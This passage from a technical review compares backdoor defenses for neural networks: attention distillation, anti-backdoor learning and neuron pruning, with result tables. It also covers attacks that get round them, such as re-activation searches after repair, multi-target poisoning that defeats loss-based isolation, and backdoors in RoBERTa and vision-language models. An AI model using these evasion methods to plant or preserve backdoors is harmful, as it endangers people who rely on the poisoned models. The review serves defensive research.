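How well NAD works depends heavily on how much clean data it has. With 20% of the training set, it brought the average attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. With 1%, or 500 CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was still 35.93% and clean accuracy fell by 4.69 points.

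### Choosing β without knowing the attack

Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack. A real defender cannot, because choosing the β that best suppresses a trigger requires having the trigger. The 7.22% is therefore closer to what NAD can achieve with good settings than to what a defender should expect.

Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, a rule that needs only clean data. A larger β generally lowers the ASR but eventually damages the model, and at 50,000 the network lost more than half its clean accuracy. The rule is sensible, but the defender has to measure accuracy on images held back from an already small set, and has to decide how much accuracy to give up without seeing how much the ASR falls. Li and colleagues do not report the six results with β chosen this way.

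Li and colleagues' adaptive test, with the BadNets patch at the center of the image, has the same problem. They again tuned the defense to the attack, using a β of 20,000 against the patch at full contrast and 10,000 against the fainter ones. The test also covered only one dataset. An attacker who controls training could do more than move and fade a patch, such as add a penalty that keeps the attention maps of triggered images close to those of clean ones. Li and colleagues left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

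### Attention relation graph distillation

NAD compares each of the student's maps only with the teacher's map from the same layer group. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also used the relations between maps from different groups. Their method, ARGD, treats each map as a node in a graph and connects every pair of nodes with an edge. The weight of an edge is the distance between its two maps after the method resizes them to a common size:

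E_ij = ‖ Γ(A_i) − Γ(A_j) ‖₂

where Γ does the resizing. WRN-16-1 has three maps and therefore three edges.

The student minimizes the usual classification loss plus three others. The node loss is the average distance between matching maps, much as in NAD. The edge loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's and the student's edge weights. The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map and gives more weight to pairs that a small learned component scores as related. The published formula adds these losses without a factor like β, so the defender has no such weight to tune.

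With 5% clean data, ARGD reduced the average ASR across six attacks to 2.41%, compared with 5.70% for NAD. Clean accuracy was 80.38% with ARGD and 79.04% with NAD. Xia and colleagues added the losses one at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Training loss | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning only | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| With node loss (equivalent to NAD) | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| With node and edge losses | 3.03% | 79.88% |
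| With all three (ARGD) | 2.41% | 80.38% |

Most of the improvement came from the edges. The paper's headline figure, an ASR up to 94.85% lower than NAD's, is a relative reduction for the Blend attack. The ASR there fell from 2.33% to 0.12%, about two percentage points.

Finetuning did surprisingly well here, leaving an average ASR of 6.29%, compared with 37.36% in the original NAD paper. NAD's advantage over it shrank from 30 points to less than one, and on SIG NAD did worse, at 11.78% against 9.12%. The two studies differ in several ways. Xia and colleagues poisoned 20% of the data in most attacks, where the NAD paper poisoned 5% to 10%, and they trained their finetuning baseline for ten more epochs than the teacher. Their CL attack was also weak, with an ASR of 45.94% before any defense. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but NAD's large lead in 2021 evidently depended on the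 original paper's backdoor and finetuning setups.

The studies also disagree about very small clean sets. With 1% of the data, Xia and colleagues found that NAD kept the ASR at 6.38% but reduced clean accuracy from 81.66% to 64.06%. ARGD did better, with an ASR of 3.58% and an accuracy of 76.57%. The original NAD paper instead reported a high ASR and a modest drop in accuracy. A different balance between the two loss terms could explain the difference.

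### Other kinds of models

NAD's maps come from the channels of convolutional networks, so applying NAD to other models takes some adaptation. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor in a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The researchers could not apply NAD directly to the language part, so they ran it on the image encoder alone. The ASR fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, while the score on GQA, a visual question-answering test, dropped from 60.45 to 57.17.

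NAD also failed in *BadBone* (2026), a study of visual prompt learning, in which users adapt a pretrained model by changing its input instead of its parameters. After NAD, the models kept most of their usefulness, but the attack worked about as well as before.

In *BackWeak* (2025), by contrast, NAD removed the backdoor. The paper's attack finetunes a model with faint triggers so that the backdoor passes to any student model that later learns from it. The backdoor consists of slight shifts in the model's internal features, which hide it from some detectors but also made it easy for NAD's realignment to erase.

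### Finding other patterns that set off the backdoor

All these tests measure whether the original trigger still works. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that this is not enough, because many patterns can push a network's internal features in the same direction as the trigger. A repair might disable one pattern and leave the others working.

To find such patterns, they first estimate the trigger's direction. They take clean images that the model classifies correctly, stamp the trigger on copies of them, and record the 512 features that feed the model's final layer. The direction is the normalized difference between the two averages:

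v = (μ_trigger − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trigger − μ_clean‖₂

To check that v captures the trigger's effect, they added it to the features of 100 clean images in a model with a BadNets backdoor. When this shift was as large as the one the trigger causes, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to almost 100%.

The search then starts from a clean image with a little random noise and looks for an image x that maximizes

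J(x) = −CE(f(x), y_t) + γ·⟨φ(x), v⟩

where f is the model, y_t the target class, φ(x) the features of x, and γ a weight, normally 1. The cross-entropy pulls the prediction toward the target class, and the inner product pulls the features along v. At each of 200 steps the search moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that increases J, then pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original image. The default limit is 8/255, though some tests allow 32/255.

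They ran the search on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, after repairing them with NAD.

| Attack | ASR of the original trigger after NAD | ASR of the new patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The original triggers do no better than chance in a ten-class problem, while the new patterns usually succeed. The results were similar for BAN, a newer defense that finetunes a model while disturbing its neurons. After BAN, the original triggers succeeded 8.58% to 21.13% of the time, and the new patterns succeeded 74.22% to 87.48% of the time.

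Abad and colleagues also finetuned models on triggered images with correct labels, as a defender could after recovering the trigger. This disabled most of the original triggers, but new patterns still worked. When they finetuned on the new patterns instead, another search with a limit of 8/255 still succeeded on 95% to 99% of images for BadNets, WaNet and Blend on CIFAR-10. For Input-Aware, the search succeeded on only 10.39% of images at that limit, but on 73.75% at 32/255.

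They used a modified version of NAD. They trained the teacher on the unpoisoned dataset, which gave the defense far more clean data than it normally has. They also set the weight of the attention maps to 0.5, whereas the NAD paper's adaptive test used 10,000 or more. If both measure the distance between maps in the same way, the maps had little influence in the newer test. The attacker's task is also easy. The search needs access to the model's parameters and computes a new pattern for every image, so it is much less convenient than a sticker on a stop sign.

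### Would the search also fool a clean model?

The new patterns are a form of adversarial noise, which also fools networks without a backdoor, so their success after a repair does not alone show that the backdoor survived. Like the optimized video trigger, they need a control on clean models, which here means running the same search on those models.

Abad and colleagues do not report that control. They tested clean models only with the original triggers and found an ASR of about 10% on CIFAR-10. This confirms that clean models do not respond to those triggers, but it does not measure how often the search would succeed on clean models. The extra pull along v does not resolve this, because a search using only the cross-entropy already reached 98.18% within 8/255 on a backdoored BadNets model.

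*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) reports a similar search and includes the missing control. Zhu, Liang and Wu kept the original trigger and added one small perturbation, the same for every image, of at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255). In tests with BackdoorBench's settings, NAD had left an average ASR of 29.04% over seven attacks, and the perturbation raised it to 97.16%. As a control, they ran the same search on clean models. For this comparison, the results for repaired models are averaged over all their attacks and defenses.

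| Network and dataset | ASR on clean models | ASR on repaired models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% |

Repaired models were easier to fool than clean ones in every case, so part of the backdoor probably remains. But the gap is smallest for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is where Abad and colleagues tested NAD. The 63% to 85% they reported is no higher than what Zhu and colleagues measured on clean models in that setting. The two searches differ in their limits and in whether each image gets its own pattern, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that much of the backdoor's apparent return is ordinary vulnerability to adversarial noise.

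*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that targeted noise within 8/255, computed on other networks, fooled a clean classifier on 41% to 76% of images and a backdoored one on 82% to 97%. The gap of about 34 points is weak evidence about NAD, because that backdoor used such noise as its trigger and nobody had repaired the model. But the clean classifier's results also show that chance is the wrong baseline.

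Neuron activity inside the networks gives better evidence that repairs leave traces of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images before and after each repair. On a scale where a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model 1, repaired models often scored high even when their ASR was close to zero. In most cases, models with higher scores were also easier to attack again.

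An attacker may not need the repaired model's parameters. Zhu and colleagues repaired backdoored models with three other defenses, computed one perturbation on those models, and applied it to models that NAD had repaired, reaching an average ASR of 99.51%. The attacker needs only some clean data and the original backdoored model, which they already have if they supplied it. This attack used a different limit on perturbation size, and Zhu and colleagues report no clean-model figure for it, so it is unknown how much of its success depends on the backdoor.

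## Training a clean model on poisoned data: anti-backdoor learning

NAD needs clean images, which a company that trains its own models on outside data may not have. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues published in 2021, uses the poisoned samples instead. It lets the network learn the backdoor, isolates some of the samples it fits fastest, and uses them to make the network forget the backdoor.

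### The loss on poisoned samples falls first

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a WRN-16-1 network normally, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean samples separately. For every attack, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six attacks, the loss on the poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. This loss generally fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates, and for BadNets it fell faster at higher poisoning rates.

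They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this. A trigger that is hard to learn either works badly or needs more poisoned samples, and an attacker wants to poison as few as possible. They also assume that the trigger always leads to the same target class, which makes the backdoor a much simpler task than telling ten kinds of object apart.

Deleting the samples with the lowest loss after about five epochs fails as a defense. Poisoned samples have a lower loss on average at that point, but some still have a high loss, and the strongest attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned samples to work. Waiting longer does not help, since many clean samples also have a low loss after about 20 epochs.

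### Holding the loss up, then unlearning

ABL therefore begins by widening the gap. For the first 20 epochs it replaces the normal loss with "local gradient ascent", which minimizes the average over all samples of

sign(ℓ(x, y) − γ) · ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the sample's label. While a sample's loss is above the floor γ, the sign is positive and the network learns from the sample as usual. When the loss drops below γ, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.5, a probability of about 61%, so the network never becomes very confident about clean samples.

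The formula pushes the loss on poisoned samples back up in exactly the same way. Li and colleagues argue that this loss falls so fast that it drops below the floor anyway. This does not follow from the formula, but the experimental evidence for it is good, at least for BadNets. After 20 epochs, they isolated the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and counted how many were poisoned. Without a floor, the share was 26% on CIFAR-10, 89% on German traffic signs and 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. With γ at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, it was 100% on all three, although training became less stable at 1.5.

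The flooding loss |ℓ − b| + b, an existing technique against overfitting, isolated poisoned samples almost as well. This is expected, because for a single sample the flooding loss has the same gradient as ABL's loss when b equals γ.

The unlearning stage uses the isolated set D_b and the remaining data D_c, and minimizes

(average of ℓ over D_c) − (average of ℓ over D_b)

The minus sign makes the network raise its loss on the isolated samples, this time without limit, while it keeps learning from the rest.

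In the paper's main formula, unlearning begins as soon as isolation is done, but the experiments added a stage between the two. After the first 20 epochs and the isolation, Li and colleagues trained the network normally for 60 epochs on the full dataset, including the poisoned samples, to recover its clean accuracy. They used only the last 20 epochs for unlearning, at a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the initial rate. The network presumably has a complete backdoor by epoch 80 and loses it during unlearning. Isolation adds about four minutes to a training run of about 40 minutes.

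### Why 500 samples are enough

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with BadNets. ABL isolates 1%, or 500 images.

| | No floor (γ = 0) | Floor of γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images among the 500 | 130 | 500 |
| Clean images among the 500 | 370 | 0 |
| Poisoned images among the other 49,500 | 4,870 | 4,500 |

Even if all 500 isolated images are poisoned, they are only a tenth of the poisoned images. If the defender discards them and retrains from scratch, 9% of the remaining data is still poisoned, which is more than enough for BadNets. When Li and colleagues tried this, the attack success rate was 100%. ABL reduced it to 3.04% using the same 500 images.

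Deleting a poisoned image only removes one example of the link between trigger and target class. Unlearning trains the network against the link itself, which all 5,000 poisoned images share, so unlearning 500 of them can undo the effect of the other 4,500. The formula also averages the isolated images separately from the rest of the data. The 500 isolated images make up all of their average, while the other 4,500 poisoned images make up only 9% of theirs, so training against the link gets about 11 times as much weight as training that reinforces it.

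Li and colleagues tested nine other ways of handling the isolated images, including shuffling their labels, adding noise to them, and finetuning without them. With 1% of the data isolated, all nine left the ASR at 99.92% or higher. Some worked much better with 20% isolated. Retraining from scratch, for example, gave an ASR of 11.21%, because the 10,000 isolated images could include all 5,000 poisoned ones. So unlearning matters most when the defender can confidently identify only a small part of the poisoned data.

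The unlearning step can also repair a finished model. Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse and 500 clean images to reconstruct a trigger pattern, then trained the model to unlearn it. This reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.12% for BadNets, 5.33% for Trojan, 1.17% for Blend and 3.21% for SIG. The repair works only if the trigger can be reconstructed by Neural Cleanse, which missed the optimized video trigger and the reflections.

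### Results against ten attacks

The CIFAR-10 tests covered six standard attacks and four that work through a network's internal features. Every ASR was above 88% before the defense.

| Attack | ASR with ABL | Clean accuracy with ABL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 86.11% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 87.46% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 84.06% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 85.34% |
| SIG | 0.09% | 88.27% |
| CL | 0% | 89.03% |
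| Feature collision | 0.08% | 82.36% |
| DFST (changes the image's style) | 5.33% | 79.78% |
| Latent backdoor | 0.06% | 80.52% |
| Composite (mixes ordinary image features) | 29.81% | 84.66% |
| Average | 7.69% | 84.76% |

NAD averaged 20.40% in the same comparison, although it had clean data. ABL models are less accurate than models trained on clean data, though Li and colleagues say they perform equally well. The same network reached 89.12% accuracy on clean data, over four points more than ABL's average. If the dataset is clean, ABL reduces accuracy only slightly, to 88.41%.

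Dynamic, Blend and the composite attack were the hardest to remove. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend's pattern mixes with the background and looks like a natural artifact, which makes it harder to isolate and unlearn. Blend was also hard to remove on the other datasets, with an ASR of 24.59% on traffic signs and 21.42% on the ImageNet subset.

The lowest ASRs, 0% and 0.09%, are oddly low, because ordinary mistakes alone should give a ten-class network with 88% accuracy an ASR of a little over 1%. The unlearned network probably still detects the trigger but has learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present.

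ABL also withstood the poisoning of half of CIFAR-10 while isolating only 1% of the data, with an ASR of 4.98% for BadNets, 16.11% for Trojan, 27.28% for Blend and 25.74% for Dynamic. At a poisoning rate of 70%, it failed against Blend and Dynamic, whose ASRs rose to 62.28% and 69.36%, while BadNets stayed at 5.02%. Li and colleagues reasonably reply that nobody should train on such a dataset.

### Models that learn the task before the backdoor

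All these networks started from random parameters, but most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, which already represents much of what a sentence means. The backdoor may then be harder to learn than the task itself. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found this in *Setting the Trap* when they applied ABL to the language model RoBERTa. They used meaningless words or an irrelevant sentence as triggers, and the model had to classify the sentiment of movie reviews from SST-2 and IMDB.

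They isolated 1% of the samples after one, five or ten epochs, with γ at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. Between 2.1% and 15.6% of the isolated samples were poisoned. Random selection would give 5% at the paper's usual poisoning rate, so ABL did worse than chance after one epoch at γ = 0.5. The samples with the lowest loss were mostly clean because the model had learned the task before the backdoor. The unlearning stage then trained the model to forget mostly clean samples, and ASRs after ABL were between 67.05% and 90.54%.

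A related problem arises in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching inputs similar representations without using class labels. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that the loss on poisoned data stands out much less there than in ordinary supervised training, because the network learns the normal task and the backdoor together. This makes it hard for ABL's isolation step to pick out poisoned examples by their loss.

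### Attacks with several target classes

These failures come from how the victim trains. The 2021 paper left open whether an attacker could keep the loss on poisoned samples high just by changing the data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed a simple way to do this in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*. The attacker uses one trigger with several target classes and chooses the target based on the image's true class. For example, a cat image with the trigger might be labeled as a truck, and a ship image with the same trigger as a deer.

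When a backdoor attack has several target classes, the network must recognize the object as well as the trigger, then map the object's class to its target class. This makes the backdoor task at least as hard as the original task. On CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned samples dropped rapidly only when the attack had a single target class. With ten target classes, it was higher than the loss on clean samples.

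Attacks of this kind are old, but researchers paid them little attention because their attack success rates (ASRs) were low. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the ordinary single-target attack had an ASR of 87.8%, compared with 43.8% for a version with ten targets. Wang and colleagues attributed the low rates to how earlier attacks mapped classes to targets, which was either at random or by shifting each class to the next. Their method trains a surrogate model, averages its features for each class, and clusters similar classes into groups. An assignment algorithm then gives each group a target class to maximize the total distance in feature space. For example, cats and dogs might share a group and both be assigned "truck" as their target. This raised the ASR by up to 28 percentage points.

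The following table shows the ASR of the improved attack after ABL.

| Poisoning rate | 2 target classes | 8 target classes | 10 target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.4% | 51.4% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| 0.6% | 77.1% | 62.6% | 61.7% |

ABL works when 100 images (0.2%) are poisoned but fails when 300 are. The missing loss gap is a plausible reason for the failure, but it does not explain why ABL works at the lower rate, where it cut the ASR with five target classes from 73.0% on an undefended model to 0.8%. Nor does it explain why ABL did worst with two targets, since the gap shrinks further as the number of targets grows. ABL may have done worst there in part because attacks with fewer targets are easier to learn and so stronger to begin with. Still, the attack requires no control over training, and it removes both regularities that ABL depends on, the fast learning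 and the single target class.

### Trapping the backdoor in a side branch

Tang and colleagues also found a way around the failure on language models. Although the full model learns the task before the backdoor, the backdoor is easier to learn from the lowest layers. These layers mainly represent words and phrases, which is enough to recognize a trigger but not to judge sentiment. A small classifier trained on the output of layer 1 fitted the poisoned samples within about 300 steps, when it had barely learned the task.

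Their defense attaches such a classifier, which they call a honeypot, to layer 1 and trains it alongside the full model. (It is unrelated to HoneypotNet, which catches model thieves.) For each sample x they compute

W(x) = honeypot's loss on x / full model's recent average loss

A low W means that the honeypot learns the sample unusually easily, which suggests poisoning, and the full model does not train on samples with W below 0.1. The defender removes the honeypot after training. On SST-2, the method reduced the ASR on RoBERTa to 6.56% for a word trigger, 20.87% for a biblical writing style and 22.90% for a sentence-structure trigger. The honeypot must start training before the full model, and with 200 warm-up steps or fewer, the ASR for the word trigger stayed at 100%.

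Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, used the same idea to improve ABL itself. The authors are from Melbourne, Fudan and Xidian, and Yige Li is again among them. Their method, E2ABL, attaches a second output, or head, to the shallow layers of a ResNet-34. This head trains alone on the whole dataset for two epochs. The method then gives every sample a score based on how its loss has changed:

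Δℓ = Σ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁) / (i − 1)², summed from i = 2

where Lᵢ is the sample's loss in epoch i. The divisor makes early drops count most.

On CIFAR-10, the 10,000 samples with the largest drops go to the second head, which learns the backdoor from them. The other 40,000 train the main head. E2ABL also takes the 500 most suspicious samples and treats the label that the second head predicts most often for them as the attacker's target class. It relabels these samples with the most probable other label according to the main head and adds them to the main head's training data. The method updates these sets after every epoch, and the defender discards the second head after training. The extra head increases training time by a quarter.

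The new labels were correct for 63.0% to 88.6% of the samples in attacks that change labels. They were never correct for the clean-label attacks CL and SIG, because the original labels were right and the method replaces them. Even wrong labels break the link between the trigger and the target class, though, and the ASRs of these two attacks were 0.18% and 0.25%.

Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 5.83% with E2ABL and 8.58% with ABL. E2ABL's clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 86.14% compared with 85.48%. E2ABL did better on the attacks that ABL handled poorly, but it did not fully defend against them.

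| Attack | ASR with ABL | ASR with E2ABL |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 16.85% | 8.95% |
| Dynamic | 18.83% | 12.15% |
| Composite | 29.28% | 25.64% |

The second head missed 8.4% of the samples poisoned by the composite attack, so about 420 poisoned images went to the main head as clean data. Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than five such images can noticeably raise the ASR. Relabeling 5% of the data instead of 1% reduced the composite attack's ASR by another eight points but also lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

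E2ABL was also, to its developers' knowledge, the first backdoor defense for time series models. On three sets of recordings, including heartbeats and gestures, attack success rates averaged between 3.07% and 6.52%. Plain ABL did nearly as well, with averages between 4.23% and 9.44%, so most of the protection comes from the original idea.

E2ABL does not address attacks with several targets. It sorts samples by how fast their loss falls and looks for a single target label, and such attacks change both the rate of loss and the number of target labels. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on language models, although placing the second head on shallow layers resembles the approach that worked for Tang and colleagues.

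Researchers were still using this approach in 2026, when Zhu, Wang and colleagues published *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. Their method adds a separate path of two or three small layers from the input straight to the classifier. In early epochs this path had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network under each of five attacks, so it was learning the backdoor first. Extra loss terms push the features and predictions of the two paths apart, and the defender deletes the small path after training. Zhu and colleagues define a backdoor attack as having one target label, so their method depends on the same assumption.

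### Sorting samples by robustness instead of loss

*Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MeCa, a method developed at Zhejiang University and Chongqing University. MeCa relies on how predictions respond when part of an image is disturbed, rather than on the loss gap. If a trigger decides the prediction, disturbing another part of the image should have little effect, whereas the same disturbance can easily change the prediction for a clean image.

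To measure this, MeCa pastes a patch of adversarial noise at a random place in each training image and compares the network's predictions before and after. Images whose predictions change most are probably clean. MeCa then applies ABL's unlearning to these images instead of the suspected poisoned ones, while training the network on the rest, and repeats the sorting each epoch. The network gradually loses its ability to perform the normal task but keeps the backdoor. Finally, MeCa assumes that every image the network misclassifies is clean and trains a new model on those images.

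Pu and colleagues compared MeCa with ABL against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Three of the attacks are designed to make poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones. TaCT uses a trigger that works only on images from one class. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch leave some triggered images correctly labeled, so the trigger predicts the target class less reliably.

| Attack | ASR with no defense | ASR with ABL | ASR with MeCa |
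|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Blend | 99.90% | 5.71% | 0.00% |
| SIG | 95.40% | 48.35% | 2.64% |
| WaNet | 51.30% | 88.57% | 0.00% |
| PhysicalBA (a Firefox logo) | 100.00% | 0.99% | 0.00% |
| TaCT | 63.20% | 48.02% | 0.00% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 53.30% | 3.41% | 0.00% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 37.30% | 99.34% | 0.00% |

ABL looks much less reliable in these tests than in its own paper, and for WaNet and Adaptive-Patch the ASR was higher with ABL than without it. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since Pu and colleagues used a γ of 0.8 instead of 0.5, a larger network, and 5 epochs of unlearning instead of 20. The result for SIG, whose ASR ABL had reduced to 0.09% in 2021, shows how much these settings could matter. Pu and colleagues rightly object that defenders cannot tune a method to an attack they know nothing about, but Li and colleagues had also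 used one setting for all ten attacks.

MeCa's results also call for some caution. Its models were about 84% accurate on average, so they should misclassify one or two percent of images as the target class, yet the reported ASR is exactly zero for seven of the eight attacks. It is also zero for an undefended model trained on clean data, so the figures may not be comparable with those in other papers. The theoretical argument for MeCa treats the network as a simple kernel model and applies as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, which is far above a 5% poisoning rate. The paper calls three of the attacks adaptive, but none of them were designed against MeCa.

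MeCa probably does not solve the problem of several target classes. All eight attacks have only one. With more than one, the prediction for a triggered image depends on the object as well as the trigger, so noise that hides the object should change the prediction. In a related test that supports this, Wang and colleagues amplified the parameters of a network's normalization layers and found that predictions for poisoned images stayed stable with one target class but quickly broke down with more. MeCa also tends to unlearn clean images, which could backfire here because a network that can no longer recognize objects cannot apply a mapping that depends on them. Wang and colleagues did not test MeCa, and neither they nor Pu and colleagues tried it on a language model.

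## Removing a backdoor by pruning neurons

Anti-backdoor learning removes a backdoor by gradient ascent on poisoned samples, which raises the loss on them. A defender with only a finished model and a few clean images cannot do this. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), Li, Lyu, Ma, Jiang and colleagues presented reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which applies gradient ascent to the clean images instead. The network loses its ability to perform its normal task but keeps the backdoor, which makes the parts responsible for the backdoor easier to find and delete.

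### Two earlier pruning rules

A convolutional layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that each produce one channel of the layer's output. Papers on pruning often call a filter a neuron, and pruning it means setting its weights to zero. Pruning defenses assume that the backdoor depends on a few filters that the normal task doesn't need. They look for these filters using only clean images, but in different ways.

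In fine-pruning, the defender averages each filter's activation on clean images in the last convolutional layer, deletes the least active filters first, and stops when accuracy on held-out images falls below a set level. Finetuning then repairs some of the damage. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found that pruning alone cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 0% for a face recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. But pruning this way misses backdoor filters that clean images also activate, and the same paper describes a "pruning-aware" attack that exploits this.

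Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, measures how easily small changes to a filter cause mistakes. The defender searches for the changes to weights and biases, within a limit ε, that most increase the loss on clean images. In a backdoored network, the resulting mistakes lean toward the target class, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) explain in the survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*. ANP then learns a mask, with one number between 0 and 1 for each filter, that minimizes

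λ·(loss with the mask) + (1 − λ)·(largest loss with the mask and changes of up to ±ε)

The number λ balances ordinary accuracy against resistance to these changes. A low mask value means the network is more stable without that filter, so the defender deletes the filter.

### Unlearn, recover, prune

RNP also learns a mask, but on a network that has already unlearned its normal task. RNP uses 1% of the training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10.

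The unlearning step starts from the backdoored parameters θ and adjusts every weight separately to solve

max over θ of the average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

where x is a clean image, y its label, f the network and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. It runs for at most 20 epochs and stops when accuracy on the clean images falls to the level of guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Continuing beyond that can ruin the network.

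The recovery step freezes the unlearned parameters θ̂ and learns a mask m that solves

min over m of the average of ℓ(f(x; m ⊙ θ̂), y), with every mask value between 0 and 1

The symbol ⊙ means that each mask value multiplies all the weights of its filter. Every value starts at 1. After another 20 epochs, the defender returns to the original parameters θ and deletes the filters whose mask values are below a threshold. The other filters keep their original weights, so the damage from unlearning does not carry over to the repaired model.

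### Why the clean task disappears first

Gradient ascent on clean images barely changes a filter that responds only to the trigger, because that filter contributes almost nothing to the predictions on those images. (Attention distillation has trouble correcting inactive channels for the same reason.) Li and colleagues add that attackers try to preserve accuracy on clean images, which tends to make the backdoor independent of the normal task.

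The unlearned network assigns most clean images to the target class. Using this bias to find the target class succeeded in every trial for ten attacks, whereas Neural Cleanse succeeded in 0% to 95% of trials, depending on the attack. Dunnett and colleagues object that the RNP paper did not validate the bias across a wide range of settings.

The bias may also explain why the mask finds the right filters. The backdoor filters may now push clean images toward the target class, so weakening them is an easy way to correct the predictions. This is simpler than the explanation from Li and colleagues, who say that recovery repurposes backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean ones. But the mask values cannot exceed 1, so recovery can only weaken filters and cannot change what they detect.

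Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to test whether each was necessary. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the clean accuracy.

| Version | BadNets | Dynamic | Feature collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RNP | 0.20% / 92.22% | 15.24% / 90.18% | 1.80% / 90.93% |
| No unlearning | 100% / 93.39% | 99.85% / 91.26% | 100% / 94.41% |
| No recovery | 0% / 40.50% | 0% / 31.20% | 7.52% / 18.23% |
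| Training on wrong labels instead of gradient ascent | 3.64% / 80.58% | 76.06% / 83.33% | 17.33% / 80.23% |

Unlearning changes single weights, while recovery only scales whole filters. This difference also matters, because if recovery could adjust every weight, it could reverse the unlearning without revealing anything about the backdoor. In a test on BadNets, the method hardly affected the backdoor when both steps worked at the same level.

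### Choosing the threshold

The threshold decides how many filters the defender deletes. For BadNets on a ResNet-18, the ASR falls very suddenly as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Filters deleted | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
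| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

As with β in attention distillation, the defender has to choose the threshold without seeing the ASR. Li and colleagues therefore prune until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points, which works here. But if a defender stopped after losing 0.6 points, the attack would still succeed 81% of the time.

### Results against twelve attacks

Li and colleagues compared RNP with other repair methods on CIFAR-10, giving each method 500 clean images. The attacks poisoned 8% or 10% of the data. All rows except the last show ASRs in percent.

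| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 15.11 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Trojan | 99.90 | 56.51 | 5.68 | 1.00 | 2.23 |
| Blend | 100 | 68.22 | 10.92 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| CL | 100 | 24.38 | 13.17 | 15.20 | 8.87 |
| SIG | 90.86 | 19.16 | 0.64 | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| Dynamic | 99.97 | 41.73 | 13.60 | 9.20 | 15.24 |
| WaNet | 99.10 | 68.92 | 17.46 | 13.14 | 10.98 |
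| Feature collision | 100 | 98.45 | 36.07 | 74.75 | 1.80 |
| DFST | 100 | 88.78 | 12.70 | 10.80 | 4.61 |
| Weight perturbation (edits a trained model's weights) | 94.39 | 23.17 | 1.71 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| LIRA (optimizes trigger and model together) | 100 | 87.78 | 32.12 | 20.25 | 13.51 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 71.86 | 85.22 | 18.51 | 23.71 | 1.09 |
| Average | 96.34 | 56.45 | 13.65 | 14.25 | 5.03 |
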